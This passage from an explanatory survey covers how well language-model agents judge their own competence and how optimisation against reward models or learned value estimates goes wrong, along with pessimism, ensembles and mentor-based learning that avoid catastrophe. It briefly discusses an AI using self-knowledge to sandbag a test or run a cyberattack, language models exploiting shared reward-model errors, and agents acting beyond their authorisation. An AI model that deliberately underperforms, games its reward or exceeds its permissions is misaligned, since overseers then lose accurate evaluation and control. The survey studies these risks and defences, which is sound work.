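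Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with small adjustments for the two newest models. They ran 512 games, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all contracts were solvable. A model that accepted or declined every contract would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

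GPT 4.1 accepted about as many contracts at the end as at the start and roughly broke even. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of its contracts, and its profits rose. GPT 4.5 and the other Sonnet models also learned to earn much more. But they hardly got better at telling which tasks they could do, and every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

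A model can increase its profit by becoming more selective, even if it gets no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 80% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and 75% confidence to the rest. If it accepts contracts at any confidence above 50%, it takes every contract and breaks even. If it accepts only at 90%, it takes 60% of the contracts and earns an average of 20 cents per offer. The AUROC is 0.70 in both cases.

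The choice of tasks limits what the game can show about self-knowledge. Apart from the adjustments for the newest models, either every model could solve a given task or none could. A model could therefore have played well with a general sense of which programming tasks are hard and no knowledge of its own particular strengths.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices followed from their forecasts. For a given level of winnings, each model nearly always accepted contracts above some threshold of confidence and declined those below it. If a model with winnings w is indifferent at a threshold p, its utility function u, which measures how much it values money, must satisfy

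p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

With a threshold of 70%, losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which partly offset their inflated forecasts.

The paper concludes that the decisions were approximately rational given those forecasts. One of its two supporting tests checks whether utility rises with wealth, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0% and 100%, so passing it is not evidence of rationality. The models also wrote each forecast and decision in a single line, forecast first, which makes it easier to keep the two consistent. Still, the models did act on their forecasts, which is good reason to blame the forecasts for the poor decisions.

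### Confidence during longer tasks

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a bug in a software project by running commands and editing files. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models worked on 499 tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task. The agent estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work.

Barkan and colleagues expected the forecasts to improve as the agents became familiar with a task, but for most models they did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT 4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The final estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the first estimates in four of the ten cases: GPT 4o, GPT 4.1, o1, and GPT 5.1 with reasoning switched off.

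The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which separated those tasks from the ones they went on to fail. But their confidence also rose gradually on the failed tasks, and the separation shrank. Several Sonnet models were significantly better at judging their work after they had submitted it. Judging the work at that point helps if somebody can still discard it, but would be too late if the task was to make a payment.

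Reasoning models were no less overconfident than the others and no better at telling tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, and they were sometimes worse. The measured overconfidence depends on how good the benchmark's tests are, because a test that rejects correct code makes an accurate forecast look too high. Faulty tests could not easily explain why the Sonnet models grew more confident during tasks whose outcome was the same throughout.

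### Training a model to judge what it can solve

Barkan and colleagues tested models as their developers released them. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tried to train the missing skill. They trained four Qwen3 models and two OLMo2 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to read a question and choose between solving it and handing it to a stronger system.

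To test what a model could do, the researchers had it answer each question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. Their most successful method was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote a short rationale and a decision, then received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the result of its five attempts and −1 if it did not.

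This kind of training can change the ability the model is learning to judge. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models to write only the correct decision, the models kept on average just 34% of their performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Such a model may learn to recognise questions it used to be able to solve. The researchers therefore measured every model's abilities again after training. With reinforcement learning, average performance stayed at or slightly above its original level.

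The table shows macro F1, their main measure of self-assessment, before and after reinforcement learning. For each of the two decisions, F1 combines how often the agent is right when it makes that decision with how often it makes that decision when it should. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.46 → 0.67 |
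| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.49 → 0.77 | 0.45 → 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.45 → 0.57 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 0.74 → 0.89 | 0.55 → 0.69 |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 0.67 → 0.89 | 0.54 → 0.66 |

A model that can solve 82% of the questions gets a macro F1 of 0.45 by always choosing to solve. Most of the Qwen3 models were barely better than that before training. After training, the larger models scored lower in both subjects, so there is no sign that larger models learn the skill more easily. The comparison may be unfair to them, though, because there are probably fewer questions they can't solve.

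The gain looks smaller when measured as plain accuracy. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters made the right decision on 87.8% of the mathematics questions. Another version, fine-tuned on rationales from a stronger model, was right on 79.0%. That version could solve 81.8% of the questions, so it would have done better by attempting them all. If the first version could solve about as many, its accuracy was about six percentage points higher than if it had never asked for help.

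Yang and colleagues report that the skill transferred to other domains and datasets, which is encouraging after Kadavath and colleagues' mixed results on a similar skill. However, Yang and colleagues' main experiments use exam questions with known answers, so they cannot show whether a model trained this way could judge its chances of moving a hospital's patient records to a new system, for example, which takes many steps and depends on software the model has not yet inspected.

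### Handing over radiology cases

Radiologists routinely pass difficult cases to colleagues, so radiology is a realistic setting for testing whether AI agents hand over tasks. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India introduced a benchmark of hard cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025). Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's model diagnosed 51% of the cases correctly, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists.

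The lab released a second version, RadLE 2.0, in July 2026, according to Ashoka University's profile page *Suvrankar Datta*. It has 200 cases and lets a model or radiologist rate confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know". Human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points. The best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

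Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the experts' accuracy, but it scored at least 230 points below them, since no model scored above 758. Most of that difference must come from when it was confident and when it declined to answer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on a third index, which combines reliable independent answers with handing uncertain cases to a specialist. Open-weight models and models built for medical use attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The researchers say that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often, much as the Sonnet models earned more by declining contracts.

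Suvrankar Datta, who leads the project, described the scoring in an interview with ReachMD. A right answer earns its confidence rating, a wrong answer loses the same amount, and "I don't know" scores zero. If an answer has confidence c and a probability p of being right, its expected score is

c · p − c · (1 − p) = c(2p − 1).

If a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right, a rating of 4 scores 0.8 points on average and a rating of 2 scores 0.4, so the best strategy is to claim full confidence whenever the diagnosis is more likely right than wrong, and otherwise to abstain. Ratings of up to 4 on 200 cases would total at most 800, so the published scale must use other weights. The same strategy is best for any weights, as long as a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one would have gained.

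RadLE 2.0 therefore rewards models for recognising when they are more likely to be wrong than right. It does not reward accurate intermediate ratings. An irreversible treatment would require a threshold much higher than 50%. The cases were deliberately hard, so the scores are a poor guide to how often the models would be wrong in a hospital's ordinary work.

### Pausing when something is missing

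Developers can also make an agent pause for reasons other than low confidence. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose *informed abstention*, in which software checks the requirements of each operation before the agent carries it out. The agent must stop if a required detail is missing, if it cannot confirm something the next step depends on, or if the user has not approved a commitment. It then asks for the missing detail or approval, or runs one limited check and hands the task over if the check fails. It also records why it stopped.

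In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, this enforcement blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Agents remained usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios in which they had authority to act.

Such checks work even if the agent is overconfident, because they depend on the operation's requirements. For the same reason, they cannot catch a task that is fully specified and approved but too difficult for the agent. An agent that reads X-rays might have the right patient, a clear image and a doctor's permission to file the report, and still make the wrong diagnosis.

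### Would an agent capable of catastrophe know its limits?

One might argue that this problem will go away as agents improve, because any agent competent enough to cause a catastrophe would also be competent enough to know its limits.

Self-monitoring makes long plans more likely to succeed. A plan with 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, works 37% of the time. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten failed steps, the plan works 90% of the time. Developers who train agents to complete long tasks are therefore likely to train some self-monitoring too. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that developers can also train self-knowledge directly, without making the model worse at its main task.

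An agent may need self-knowledge even more when its plans are harmful. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can expose the attacker, so an agent that can predict its failures is more dangerous. An AI that wanted to get a chosen low score on a test would also have to know which questions it could answer. They conclude that poor self-knowledge limits the current risk from several kinds of misaligned behaviour, but warn that calibration could improve quickly.

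But an agent can also complete long plans by making fewer mistakes. With a 99.9% chance of success at each step, the 100-step plan works 90% of the time without any self-monitoring. In the SWE-bench experiment, models that solved more tasks were typically no better at predicting which ones they would solve. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who evaluated fourteen models over eighteen months. Accuracy improved substantially, but acting without the required authorisation or beyond the agent's operational limits remained among the most persistent faults. This evidence comes from tasks much shorter than a deliberate catastrophe would require, so such plans may still need better self-monitoring.

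An agent needs much less competence to cause an accident than to carry out a deliberate plan. Microsoft's AI Red Team described a type of failure in which an agent deletes a whole database table when a user asks it to "get rid of" one record. Such an agent could be rightly confident that its command would work, because deleting a table is easy. But that confidence gives no warning that it has misunderstood what the user wanted.

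Another difficulty is that feedback comes only from situations that an agent or its developers have already encountered. Suppose developers use the reward of Yang and colleagues on 10,000 tasks, including ten of a rare kind that the agent cannot do. Wrongly attempting all ten lowers the agent's total reward by only 20 points out of a possible 10,000, so training does very little to correct the error. If the training tasks don't include the rare kind, training does nothing to correct it. Developers can add simulations of rare disasters, but only of those they think of.

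Skill at frequent tasks may then be a poor predictor of skill at rare ones. Datta told ReachMD that chest X-ray models trained on many cases of pneumonia tend to be good at finding it but often miss rarer findings that their training data lacked, such as broken collarbones or small nodules. If an agent learns to assess itself from the same data, its self-assessment may have the same gaps.

A defender of the argument can reply that an agent can recognise a situation as unfamiliar without having met it before. The transfer that Yang and colleagues report gives this some support, as does the contract game, in which several models became more selective within nine offers. But those models had first seen some of their own attempts fail, at a cost of $1 each. An agent whose first failure is irreversible would have to be cautious before it had ever failed.

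## Does searching for the best action lead a predictor outside its competence?

An agent can predict its chance of completing a task somebody else chose, but it can also use predictions to choose its own actions, by predicting the value of each available action and taking the one with the highest prediction. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how patients respond to different doses of a drug. If doctors choose the doses, the model only has to be accurate for the doses they use. But if the hospital searches every possible dose for the best predicted outcome, the model has to be accurate for the dose it ranks highest. That dose may rank highest because it works well or because the model overestimates it. Large overestimates are most likely where there is little data, so the search may recommend a dose that hardly anyone has tried.

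### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the estimate for each option is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write V for an action's estimated value and μ for its true value. Let a be the action with the highest estimate and b the action that is truly best. Then

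V_a − μ_a ≥ V_a − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as a, and the second because a has the higher estimate. Because b's estimate is unbiased, the last expression averages zero. The disappointment, V_a − μ_a, therefore cannot be negative on average, and its average is positive whenever errors sometimes change which action looks best.

To see how large the overestimate can be, suppose that every action is truly worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(v) is the probability that a single estimate is below v, then the probability that all n estimates are below v, and therefore that the highest is, is Φ(v)ⁿ. The average of the highest estimate can be calculated from this formula.

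| Actions compared | Average estimate for the best-looking action | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

The disappointment is smaller when the actions' true values differ, because the action that looks best is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average disappointment for three actions worth −1, 0 and 1 from 0.22 to 0.54 after finding an error in the simulation for their original paper.

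Errors that all the actions share do less harm. If a model overestimates every dose by the same amount, it still ranks the doses correctly, and the size of the overestimate does not depend on how many doses the hospital compares.

### Why a wider search finds unfamiliar actions

In the table, every estimate is equally reliable. Suppose instead that errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 99% of actions that are familiar and 10 for the 1% that are unfamiliar. True values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The next table gives approximate averages for the action with the highest estimate.

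| Actions compared | Estimated value | True value | Chance that the action is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 4% |
| 100 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.2 | 98% |

A wider search helps at first because it finds better familiar actions. With 1,000 actions, about ten are unfamiliar, and one of them is almost always overestimated enough to outrank every familiar action. The chosen action's true value then falls close to the average of all actions, while its estimated value keeps rising. Testing this predictor on random actions would show tiny errors 99% of the time, yet the search would choose an action from the other 1% almost every time.

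### Learning from fixed data

A reinforcement learning agent that learns by acting can correct an overestimate of an action's value, because it tries the action and sees the result. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed record of past actions, such as hospital files. This avoids dangerous trial and error, but nothing in the record corrects an overestimate of an action that nobody took.

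Many methods learn a function Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s. They fit it to targets of the form

reward + γ · (highest Q among the actions available next),

where γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Each target contains a search for the best next action, so the optimizer's curse enters the training data and accumulates. Suppose every action is truly worth 0, each situation offers ten actions, γ is 0.9, and each round of fitting adds fresh errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The search overestimates by 0.154 in one round. The next round's targets inherit that excess and add more, until the average overestimate levels off at 0.9 × 0.154 / (1 − 0.9), or about 1.4.

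*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most failures of ordinary methods on fixed data to large errors in Q for actions outside the dataset, which can make training unstable. One response is to restrict the agent to actions like those in the dataset. But an agent restricted in this way can't do much better than the people who produced the data, and they may have acted badly.

### How over-optimisation spoils a reward model

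Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human preferences. They show people pairs of responses, train a *reward model* to predict which response people prefer, and then search for responses that the reward model scores highly. In *best-of-n* search, the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Alternatively, the developer can train the language model by reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward.

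*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this search continues. The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human judgements of so many responses would have cost too much. They used it to label pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then searched for responses that a smaller model scored highly and checked them with the gold model.

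The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. The researchers measured the amount of search by the KL divergence between the language model's original responses and the selected ones. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for its square root, the gain in gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

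where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 responses and is down to 0.75 with about 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell only after more search. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original responses had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

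The simplest form of the optimizer's curse cannot explain the fall. If the reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of true quality, responses with higher scores would still be better on average, though by less than their scores suggest. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that search moves responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model gives them higher scores, and search then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

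### How much search the data can support

Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements are used in place of the gold score.

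Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of human comparisons can support. In their model, the true qualities of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that the average gain is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%.

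The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score grew roughly as √(log M), although log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. They found each peak by checking the gold scores, so a developer without the true scores could not find it this way. Their theory also does little to predict how bad the result is after too much search. For that they cite *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which studies a similar model where an agent optimising over a large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability.

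### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

*Pessimism* is a remedy that makes uncertain actions look worse. MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, first trains a model on the fixed record to predict what each action leads to. The agent then practises inside this learned model, where it might discover actions that earn high reward only because the model is wrong. MOPO therefore replaces the reward r(s, a) with

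r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, the agent's real total reward is at least as high as its penalised total in the learned model. The agent can therefore leave familiar territory when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, without being misled about the result.

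The penalty required for the guarantee can be large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the penalty weight λ has to be 99 unless the developer knows more about the task. If a learned model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong outcomes, the penalty is 0.99, which cancels almost all of the maximum reward. Developers usually tune λ instead, which gives up the guarantee.

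They also cannot tell whether u is large enough. Yu and colleagues' proof assumes an oracle that supplies u, but their practical version uses the variance that the learned model predicts. This variance can be high for a familiar action with random results and low for an unfamiliar action that the model misjudges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement within an ensemble as the typical choice for u. Disagreement is a more direct measure of ignorance, but it does not reveal an error that all the members make.

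MOPO still did substantially better than earlier methods on a standard set of offline tasks and on two tasks that required going beyond the recorded behaviour. Later results are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the method to real robots. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the dataset contains expert behaviour. Too much pessimism or a poor estimate of u could cause such a failure.

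### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can apply the same idea to reward models by training several and distrusting responses whose scores vary widely between them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. Suppose the five models score one response 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score another 1.5. The second response gets 1.5 under every rule. The first has an average of 1.8, so it ranks higher under that rule, but its lowest score is 1 and its penalised score is 0.52 with λ = 0.5, so both cautious rules rank it lower.

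The researchers followed Gao and colleagues' setup, with a gold model in place of people, but in some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n search with up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule over-optimised, but the plain average did when labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty on divergence. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

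Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using data labelled by people. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then turned each one into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed more about responses that search had selected. Reward models built from different pretrained models disagreed most and made the best ensembles. On a summarisation task, best-of-n search with such an ensemble beat the original language model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built from one pretrained model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

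Reinforcement learning nevertheless exploited errors that all the reward models in the ensemble shared. A language model trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the human data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that claims less contains fewer mistakes. Every reward model gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so using the lowest score or penalising variance could not have prevented them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models had all extrapolated from the human data in the same wrong way.

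Pretraining five models takes a lot of computation, so much of the later work is on ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that attach several small output layers or adapters to one shared model, and others that average the weights of several reward models. Ensemble members that share one pretrained model lack the variety that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

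### Can a prior remove the bias?

Smith and Winkler proposed a different remedy, which they called "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the decision maker states a prior for the actions' true values, for example a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. If an estimate V has an error with standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule replaces it with

m + (V − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

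Suppose m = 0 and τ = 1. If a well-studied action has an estimate of 1.0 with σ = 0.5, the estimate shrinks to 0.8. If a little-studied action has an estimate of 2.0 with σ = 2, the estimate shrinks to 0.4, so the search now chooses the well-studied action. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the chosen action is worth its shrunken estimate on average, however many actions the search compared. Shrinkage therefore does remove the curse in this idealised case.

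Ben-Haim asks where the required probability distributions would come from. If the actions resemble many earlier ones with known results, a developer can estimate m and τ from their results. If the developer overestimates τ, part of the bias remains. Suppose the true values of ten actions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the developer assumes 1, and σ is 1. The best-looking action then has an average shrunken estimate of 0.86 but an average true value of 0.34.

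Knowing σ for each action matters even more. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, dividing the estimates for unfamiliar actions by 101 and those for familiar ones by 1.01 raises the true value of the chosen action from about 0.2 to about 3.2. A developer who can't tell the two groups apart and uses the average error variance for every action would roughly halve all the estimates. This leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search still picks the same unfamiliar action. Shrinkage therefore depends on recognising unfamiliar actions, just as pessimism does.

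Even with the right σ, a prior based on ordinary actions may not suit a new action. If no dose in a hospital's records killed a patient, the prior reflects only survivable doses. Shrinking the predicted benefit of an untried, much higher dose moves it towards the average recorded result, which may be far better than the dose's actual effect. A penalty for uncertainty can push the estimate below that average. Pessimism is therefore safer than shrinkage when the worst outcome is missing from the records, provided that the estimated uncertainty is high for the untried dose.

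## Can an agent learn to ask for help before an irreversible mistake?

Pessimism can keep an agent away from an untried dose of a drug, but it also keeps the agent from finding out whether the dose works. The agent could instead ask a doctor what to do in the current situation. Learning theorists call this kind of supervisor a *mentor*. They want the agent to ask before it makes an irreparable mistake, or *catastrophe*, and to need the mentor less as it learns.

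### Why a shrinking average is not enough

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its *regret*, the difference between the reward it earned and what a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) would have earned. An agent passes if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero, even if its total regret keeps growing.

Suppose an agent makes √T errors in T steps, and each error has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Over 10,000 steps, it makes 100 errors and has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Over a million steps, it makes 1,000 errors. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, which counts as successful learning, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe has fallen to 0.004%.

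Small risks at every step add up. An agent that stays safe with probability 99.9% at each of 1,000 steps has about a 37% chance of getting through all of them safely. For a 99% chance, the risk per step has to be about one in 100,000.

### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the basic difficulty as a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). The agent has seen nothing that shows which is which, so any way of choosing fails in at least one of the two possible cases.

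Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for example because someone resets it after each attempt. Some researchers instead compare the agent with a good policy that starts from the agent's current state. An agent trapped where no action would earn more reward meets that standard perfectly, even if its own mistake put it there.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms built on such assumptions often explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot if the simulator leaves out important details.

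### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose the best action at least occasionally. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor who picks at random meets both conditions, so the agent can end up choosing better actions than its advisor.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and drops those that become too improbable. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for it for a while before picking again. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, the action might be a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

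In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent needs to delegate only once to learn which action is the trap. Its two hypotheses disagree about this, so it delegates, and the advisor takes the first action. A safe advisor would never take that action if it led to Hell, so the agent rules out the hypothesis that it does.

Kosoy proved upper limits on regret and on the number of delegations. Apart from constant factors, making the agent's planning period 10,000 times as long raises the limit on delegations only tenfold and cuts the limit on average regret to a tenth. However, the limit on regret grows roughly with the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses, so increasing the hypotheses from 100 to 10,000 raises it about a thousandfold.

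### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can have infinitely many hypotheses, called world-models. The agent ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest.

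Suppose three models have posterior probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two. A new action would earn 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, while a familiar action would earn 0.5 and 0.4. The new action is better on average, but the agent prefers the familiar one because its worst case is 0.4 and the new action's is 0.1.

To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. It asks for help when that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the mentor would get 0.8, the agent's worst-case reward is 0.4, and the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent asks with 20% probability. It also asks whenever its best worst-case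 reward is zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of asking falls to zero over time and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Their safety theorem shows that, by setting β high enough, the designer can make the probability that the agent ever causes an unprecedented event as small as they like. The designer doesn't have to list the events to avoid, provided the set of world-models is rich enough to describe them.

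Suppose one world-model matches the true one until some event E first happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models fit every observation equally well, so no evidence can favor the true one. If the other model's prior probability is 0.1%, there is at least a 99% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.001% before E happens. In that case, an agent with β = 99.999% keeps considering it. Any action certain to cause E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. This protection ends if the mentor causes E, because E then has a precedent.

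### Bounding harm and doubting the stated goal

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2024 to check actions that another system proposes. Their method searches for a hypothesis that is plausible given the data and predicts a high probability of harm, then uses that prediction to bound the true risk. For example, if the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 1%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.05%. If it doesn't, the highest risk predicted by any hypothesis with a posterior of at least 0.05% is an upper bound on the true risk. A developer could block every action whose bound is too high.

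An agent can also be wrong about its goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design* in 2017 for cases where a designer wrote a reward function with only the training environment in mind. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, on the assumption that it led to good behaviour in training. Roughly,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true reward earned in training by following the written one),

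where β here measures how well the designer chose the written reward.

Suppose a robot's training environment contained grass and dirt but no lava. The reward the designer wrote is then equally consistent with any value for lava, so the robot's posterior for that value is the same as its prior. The always-black corner pixels in the digit images had the same effect on Bayesian networks, where it did harm, but here it can be useful. If the value of crossing lava could be anything from −10 to 10, a robot that plans for the average treats lava as harmless, while one that plans for the worst case goes around it. But if the robot's description of the ground doesn't distinguish lava from dirt, planning for the worst case won't make it avoid lava.

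### The need for a prior that includes the truth

All four proposals rely on a prior that gives some probability to the truth. Kosoy's list must contain the true world and the true advisor, and Cohen and Hutter's sets must contain the true world-model and the mentor's true policy. Bengio and colleagues' bound requires the true hypothesis to be among the candidates, and inverse reward design requires its candidate rewards to include the designer's true reward. If the truth is missing, the posterior can put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, as it did for the learner that could fit only straight lines.

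The assumption that the agent's set of world-models includes the true one is easy to accept if the set is large enough. Cohen and Hutter suggest using every world-model that a computer program could approximate, but nobody can calculate a posterior over all of those. An agent can calculate one over a short list, but the assumption is then much less believable.

### Maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe

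Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian inference over world-models altogether. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and chooses an action y_t, or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. Let μ(x, y) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product

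μ(x₁, y₁) · μ(x₂, y₂) · … · μ(x_T, y_T).

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never observes μ. This is realistic, since a driver who runs a red light and survives does not learn how likely a crash was.

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. The paper assumes *local generalization*. Writing m(x) for the mentor's action on x, there must be a constant L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

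|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is how much the chance of safety changes if the agent faces x but does what the mentor did on x′. The right side is L times the distance between x and x′. If L is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's earlier action adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

### An impossibility theorem

Local generalization is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, meaning that the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment where the mentor would be perfectly safe.

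The proof uses inputs between 0 and 1, divided into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and the other adds a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to L/(2f) in the middle. A coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so the agent can't learn anything about the next section from the mentor's answer in this one.

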